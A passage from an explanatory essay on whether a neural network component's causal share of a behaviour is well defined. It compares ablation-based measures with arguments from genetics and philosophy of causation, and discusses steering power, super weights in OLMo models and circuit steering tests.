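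|---|---|---|---|
| Removal fraction | What would we lose by disabling only this part? | 100% | 0% |
| Recovered fraction | What could this part do with the others disabled? | 0% | 100% |
| Shapley value | How can we divide the whole effect so that the shares add up? | 50% | 50% |
| Regression weight | How much does this part help, on average, under random damage of a given kind? | 50% | 50% |
| Degree of responsibility | How many other changes would make the outcome depend on this part? | 1 | 1/2 |

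Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to check how well a system tolerates faults. If no component has a degree above 1/3, the system can survive any two failures. Shapley values can't provide this guarantee, since 100 parts could each have a value of 1% whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough.

Someone who wants to shut down a behaviour by disabling a set of components needs the removal fraction of the whole set. Scores for individual components can only help them choose which components to include.

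## Whether causal share is a well-defined quantity

A circuit's causal share would be the proportion of a behaviour that is due to that circuit. Removal fractions, recovered fractions and Shapley values can all seem to measure this proportion, but they can give 0%, 100% and 50% respectively for the same part of a network. An influential argument from a similar dispute in genetics, about genes and environments, implies that no such proportion exists when causes interact.

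### The argument against a unique share

Applied to networks, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Shares of a behaviour must add up to the whole behaviour.
2. Unless someone adopts a convention for dividing joint effects, the effects of separate causes add up to the whole only if the causes don't interact.
3. The parts of a network interact.
4. Therefore, no part of a network has a unique share of its behaviour.

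The original version of this argument is in Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure what each contributed by counting their bricks. But if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't tell us how much of the wall each person built. Lewontin considers it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

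The two bricklayers are like the toy network whose output is 6A + 4B, while the mortar mixer and the bricklayer are like the toy network whose output requires both parts.

### Dividing variation instead

Geneticists often divide the variation in a trait rather than the trait itself. They ask how much of a population's variance in height (the average squared distance from the mean) is associated with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. The genetic proportion is called heritability, and the general technique is called analysis of variance.

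Lewontin objects that the result holds only for the population studied. The toy network that outputs 10 when A and B are both on, and 0 otherwise, shows why. Suppose A and B switch on and off independently across prompts. The table divides the variance of the output into parts associated with A and with B, and a remainder for their interaction.

| How often A is on | How often B is on | A's share | B's share | Interaction |
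|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The network follows the same rule in every row, and only the mix of prompts differs. A gets most of the credit when B is nearly always on, because the output then varies mainly with A. The interaction also looks small in the first two rows, although neither part can produce any output alone. Lewontin warns that studies of a limited range of environments usually underestimate interaction in this way.

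A variance share also doesn't predict how the output's variance changes when an experimenter removes a source of variation. In the last row the variance is 18.75, but it rises to 25 if the experimenter holds B on so that only A varies.

A cause can also have a small variance share because it hardly varies. Lewontin notes that genetic variance may be low because the genes have little effect on the trait, or because everyone in the population has the same versions of them. The neurons that Yavuz studied in Qwen3-0.6B resemble genes that everyone shares, because their activations were nearly the same on every question.

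Lewontin's alternative is the norm of reaction, a table or curve that gives the trait for every combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for a network is a table of its output for every combination of intact and ablated parts. For two parts, the table takes four measurements and contains everything that the competing percentages summarise. For all the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, it would take far more measurements than anyone could make.

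### How much a cause contributed and how much difference it made

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that people who ask how important a cause is may be asking how much it contributed to the effect or how much difference it made. The question about contribution may have no answer when causes interact, whereas the question about difference can have one, though it depends on facts outside the case.

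For example, suppose one of the two bricklayers laid 600 of the wall's 1,000 bricks. Anyone who watched the work could measure that contribution. But watching wouldn't reveal how much shorter the wall would have been without this bricklayer, because that depends on whom the builder would have hired instead. If the replacement had been equally fast, the wall would have been just as tall.

Sober's distinction suggests why replacement values cause so much trouble, though he was not writing about neural networks. An ablation measures the difference between the normal run and an alternative, and nothing in the normal run determines which alternative to use. On this reading, the different results for the 26 indirect object heads under different replacements are not evidence that a correct replacement remains to be found.

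Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, includes the alternative in the definition. (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance.) The strength of a cause is

strength = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level to compare it with, and W is the background conditions, which stay the same. Dividing by the actual effect gives a relative strength. With a floor of zero, this is the removal fraction, with C₀ as the replacement value and the rest of the network as W.

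Northcott argues that variance shares are a poor guide to action, and illustrates this with an invented population of plants. A third of them get each of three fertilisers, and a third belong to each of three breeds. The analysis of variance attributes 36 times as much variation to fertiliser as to breed. A farmer might have these options:

| Change | Gain in average height |
|---|---|
| Give the best fertiliser to 40% of plants instead of a third | 3 |
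| Give the best fertiliser to half the plants | 7.5 |
| Grow the tallest breed for two thirds of plants | 2.5 |
| Grow only the tallest breed | 5 |

A farmer choosing between the first option and the last should change the breed, even though fertiliser accounts for nearly all the variation. Northcott also objects that variance measures the spread of the plants' heights, while farmers usually care about how tall the plants grow.

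Unlike Lewontin, Northcott thinks we can compare the causes of a single plant's height. A plant of the tallest breed with the best fertiliser is 85 units tall. It would be 55 with the average fertiliser and 80 if it were the normal breed, so the fertiliser has a strength of 30 and the breed a strength of 5. If we instead compare it with having no genes or no environment, there is no plant, so genes and environment each have a strength of 85. Both results are correct, but the strengths in the second comparison add up to twice the plant's height.

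### Whether shares must add up

Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, rejects the idea that causal credit must add up to a fixed total. On the usual account of the Battle of Waterloo, neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. Taking away either army would have changed the outcome, so each has a strength of 1 on a scale where victory counts as 1, and Northcott accepts that the two strengths add up to 2. Each army's strength would still be 1 even if the British had ten times as many soldiers as the Prussians.

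This is a good reply to the argument's first premise if researchers only want to know what happens when they remove a circuit, because a removal fraction of 60% is meaningful whether or not the other fractions add up to 40%. But people usually expect a share of 60% to leave 40% for everything else, so that no other circuit can have more than 40%. A removal fraction of 60% doesn't guarantee either. The Waterloo example also shows that a component's size is a poor guide to its importance, since a circuit with 1% of a network's connections can be as necessary as the other 99%.

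### Whether a convention can settle the division

Researchers can make shares add up by adopting a rule such as the Shapley value. Needing a convention isn't a fatal objection in itself, since measuring length also requires one. But a table that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet, whereas changing from removal fractions to recovered fractions can reverse the ranking of two components. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets its four conditions, but a component's value can still change when an experimenter divides the rest of the network differently.

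Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that there is no good reason to single out one measure as the degree of causation. In a forest fire, oxygen scores highly on necessity, because the fire could not have started without it. Lightning scores highly on sufficiency, because a strike makes a fire likely, whereas forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. Similarly, one author of their own paper might have supplied the central idea, another worked the most hours, and a third written the most words. The question of who contributed most has no answer until someone specifies what to count.

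If one cause is called "more of a cause" because it was more necessary, they suggest simply saying that it was more necessary. The equivalent for circuits would be to report that removing a circuit lowers the logit difference by 40%, without adding that the circuit therefore controls 40% of the behaviour. Redwood similarly cautioned that it did not consider its own loss recovered score very meaningful as a fraction.

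Baron and colleagues also argue that the measures can't be combined into an overall ranking. They rely on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a few modest conditions at once, such as ranking one option above another when every voter does. This argument is weaker for circuits because the theorem applies when only the order of the options is known, while removal and recovered fractions are numbers on the same scale. Researchers can therefore average the two fractions without breaking the conditions, but nothing about the network requires giving them equal weight.

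Their scepticism is also limited to particular events, such as one fire. They find it plausible that general causes differ in strength, for example that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in a given population. A claim about a circuit's average effect over many prompts is closer to this kind. But their reason for doubt applies to averages too, since removal and recovered fractions can differ as much over a thousand prompts as on one.

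### When interactions are small

Parts of a transformer do generally interact, but the argument holds only if the interactions are large enough to matter. If a component adds between 28% and 32% of the behaviour whichever other parts are intact, its removal fraction, recovered fraction and Shapley value all lie in that range, and "about 30%" is a reasonable answer. By contrast, the effect of S-inhibition head 8.6 varied about sixfold depending on which other heads were intact.

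Yavuz's groups of neurons, whose effects nearly added up, are closer to the favourable case. Lewontin would still object to treating them as additive in general, because finding little interaction within a narrow range is weak evidence about a wider one, as the first two rows of the variance table show. The neurons' effects might stop adding up with other prompts or larger changes to the activations. Lewontin makes the same objection to calling additivity a first approximation, because such an approximation, like attribution patching, is reliable only near its starting point.

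The argument's second premise understates the problem, because a causal share depends on the chosen comparison even when the causes don't interact. The factors in Northcott's plant example don't interact, yet which one matters more still depends on which changes the farmer compares. In the network that outputs 6A + 4B, A's share is 60% when each part is compared with zero. If A is instead compared with being half on, its effect is 3, and its share of the combined effect falls to 3/7, or 43%.

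### Whether fixing the choices fixes the share

A more moderate view is that a share is well defined once researchers have fixed the metric, the inputs, the replacement value and the units. Speed is similar. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are well defined.

This view is right about individual measurements. Once those choices are fixed, anyone who removes the same circuit should get the same removal fraction, apart from sampling error. Fixing the metric also settles disputes that seem to be about causes but are really about what to explain. Northcott gives the example of a government with 30 possible policies, five of them radical. Investors threaten to withdraw their money if it chooses a radical one, and a minister then picks one of the other 25. The threat explains why the policy isn't radical, and the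 minister's choice explains why it is this conventional policy rather than another. Similarly, a circuit's effect on the logit difference between two names measures its contribution to choosing between them, but not to determining that a name comes next.

But the four choices don't determine a share when parts interact. In the toy network where either part alone is enough, the three measures give different values for A's share even with all four choices fixed. The choices determine the output for each combination of parts, but researchers also need a formula to turn those outputs into one number. Each formula defines a precise quantity, but "causal share" could refer to any of them.

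### Postulates for causal strength

Another way to choose a formula is to decide in advance what properties it should have. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, do this for the arrows in a causal graph. They use mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another. Their five postulates are, in simplified form:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still be consistent with the statistical dependencies among the variables.
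- If the only arrow in the graph runs from X to Y, its strength is the mutual information between X and Y.
- The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs.
- The strength of the arrow from X to Y is at least the mutual information between them that remains when Y's other direct causes are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

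Their measure meets all five. To cut the arrow from X to Y, they replace the value Y receives from X with a random one, drawn from the values X normally takes and independent of everything else. When they cut several arrows, they draw a separate value for each. Cutting one arrow this way is close to resampling a single connection in a network. The arrow's strength is the KL divergence between the original distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut.

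None of the postulates requires strengths to add up, and with redundant causes they don't. Suppose three components each receive a copy of a random bit, and the output is their majority vote. Cutting one arrow to the output changes nothing, because the other two copies outvote the random value that replaces it, so each arrow has a strength of zero. Cutting two leaves the output correct three quarters of the time, which gives a strength of 0.42 bits. Cutting all three gives 1 bit, which is all the information the arrows carry.

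The separate strengths can also add up to more than the joint strength. Suppose two components receive copies of the same random bit, and the output is 1 only if the copies differ. The copies always match, so the output is always 0. Cutting either arrow makes the output random, so each arrow has a strength of 1 bit. Cutting both has the same effect, so the joint strength is also 1 bit, while the separate strengths add up to 2.

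Janzing and colleagues' measure handles redundancy correctly if researchers cut the right arrows together, but it doesn't divide the combined effect among those arrows. They don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and they think the right measure may depend on its purpose.

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) later proposed contributions that add up, in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. In their example, one train makes a second train late, which delays a third. The second train's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it adds itself, not the delay it inherits from the first. They measure how much learning each train's own added delay reduces uncertainty about the final delay. Averaging over all orders of learning these delays, as the Shapley value does, makes the contributions add up to the total uncertainty.

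This works well for finding where variation originates, but it gives a strange result for a transformer. Fixing the prompt fixes every activation in a normal run, so no component adds variation of its own. If the prompt is included as a cause, it gets 100% of the credit and every component gets zero.

### Share and steering power

Even a well-defined share would not show what a component could make the network do. The component's steering power is the range of outputs it could produce by taking different values while the rest of the network responds normally. The later paper by Janzing and colleagues illustrates the difference with the driver of a bank's money transporter, who could greatly reduce the bank's revenue by stealing the money. But if drivers never steal, they contribute nothing to the variation in revenue.

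Janzing and colleagues similarly distinguish an arrow's factual influence from its potential influence. Mutual information measures factual influence, using the values X normally takes. Channel capacity measures potential influence, which is the most information the arrow could carry if someone chose how often X takes each value. They prefer mutual information for their own measure, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from limited data.

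Mutual information and channel capacity can be very different for a component that is rarely on. Suppose a component is on for one prompt in 1,000, and the network gives one answer when the component is on and another when it is off. The mutual information between the component's state and the answer is about 0.011 bits, but the channel capacity is 1 bit, because an experimenter could choose the answer on any prompt by turning the component on or off.

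A component that never changes has zero mutual information with everything, but it may still have steering power. For Yavuz's neurons, a plausible formula for the margin was (0.73 + 0.27c) × e, where c is always 1 and e is the evidence for the right answer. If that formula still held for unusual values of c, setting c to −3 would make the margin slightly negative and reverse every answer, and setting it to 10 would make the network much more confident. But c's steering power would be narrow, because it could never select a particular answer independently of the evidence.

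Steering power depends on which values the component is allowed to take. If an experimenter can write any vector at all, a head in the last layer can outweigh the rest of the residual sum and greatly change the prediction. By that standard, many components have high steering power, including some that could never produce such vectors themselves. Restricting the values to those a component takes on real inputs gives a more useful answer, but it can miss a switch that none of the test inputs turns on.

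### Super weights

A component can be essential to a network without being a good way to steer it. An extreme case is what Yu and colleagues (2024) called super weights, individual weights among the billions in a language model whose removal ruins the model's predictions. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of n means the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among n tokens.

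In OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, setting the super weights to zero raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. The model's accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. If the accuracy expected from guessing counts as zero, the removal fraction is 27%, even though the model could no longer predict ordinary text. In the smaller OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 27.0%, a removal fraction of 94%.

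Super weights may not exist in every model. Subramanian and colleagues removed some of the largest weights from five models for which they had no published super weight positions, and found no measurable effect. This shows that size alone doesn't make a weight critical, but other weights in those models might be critical.

The effect of super weights seems to be nearly the same for any text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 samples that Subramanian and colleagues tested. Earlier research had found that some very large activations stay constant across inputs, and Yu and colleagues traced such activations to super weights. If these activations are constant, they are necessary for almost everything the model does but don't help determine its output for any particular text.

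Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve the models by training only the most important weights, using between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights, including super weights. Accuracy on the science questions fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers, OLMo-1B's accuracy rose to 64.2%. This shows that a very high removal fraction doesn't make a component a useful control. But it is only indirect evidence about steering, because the trained sets were much larger than the few super weights and another training method might have worked better.

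### Whether a small part can steer a large network

Steering power is the relevant notion here. A part can have it despite a small causal share on ordinary prompts, as the rare switch shows, and a removal fraction near 100% doesn't establish it, as the super weights show. To test for steering power, an experimenter has to set the part to several different values and check whether the output changes predictably with them across many prompts. A drop in performance isn't enough evidence, because damaging a necessary part also causes one.

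Some small circuits have passed a limited version of this test. For example, the verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1b could switch the model's average preference between "is" and "are", though the experiment gives no evidence that it could steer anything else.

Such tests show what happens when an experimenter sets the values of one part of the network. In normal use, that part's inputs and weights determine its values, so a part that could redirect the output may never do so. To find out whether it does, researchers also need to know which inputs produce the relevant values and whether the rest of the network then overrides their effect. For example, when the chess network Leela fails a puzzle, its later layers override the look-ahead.
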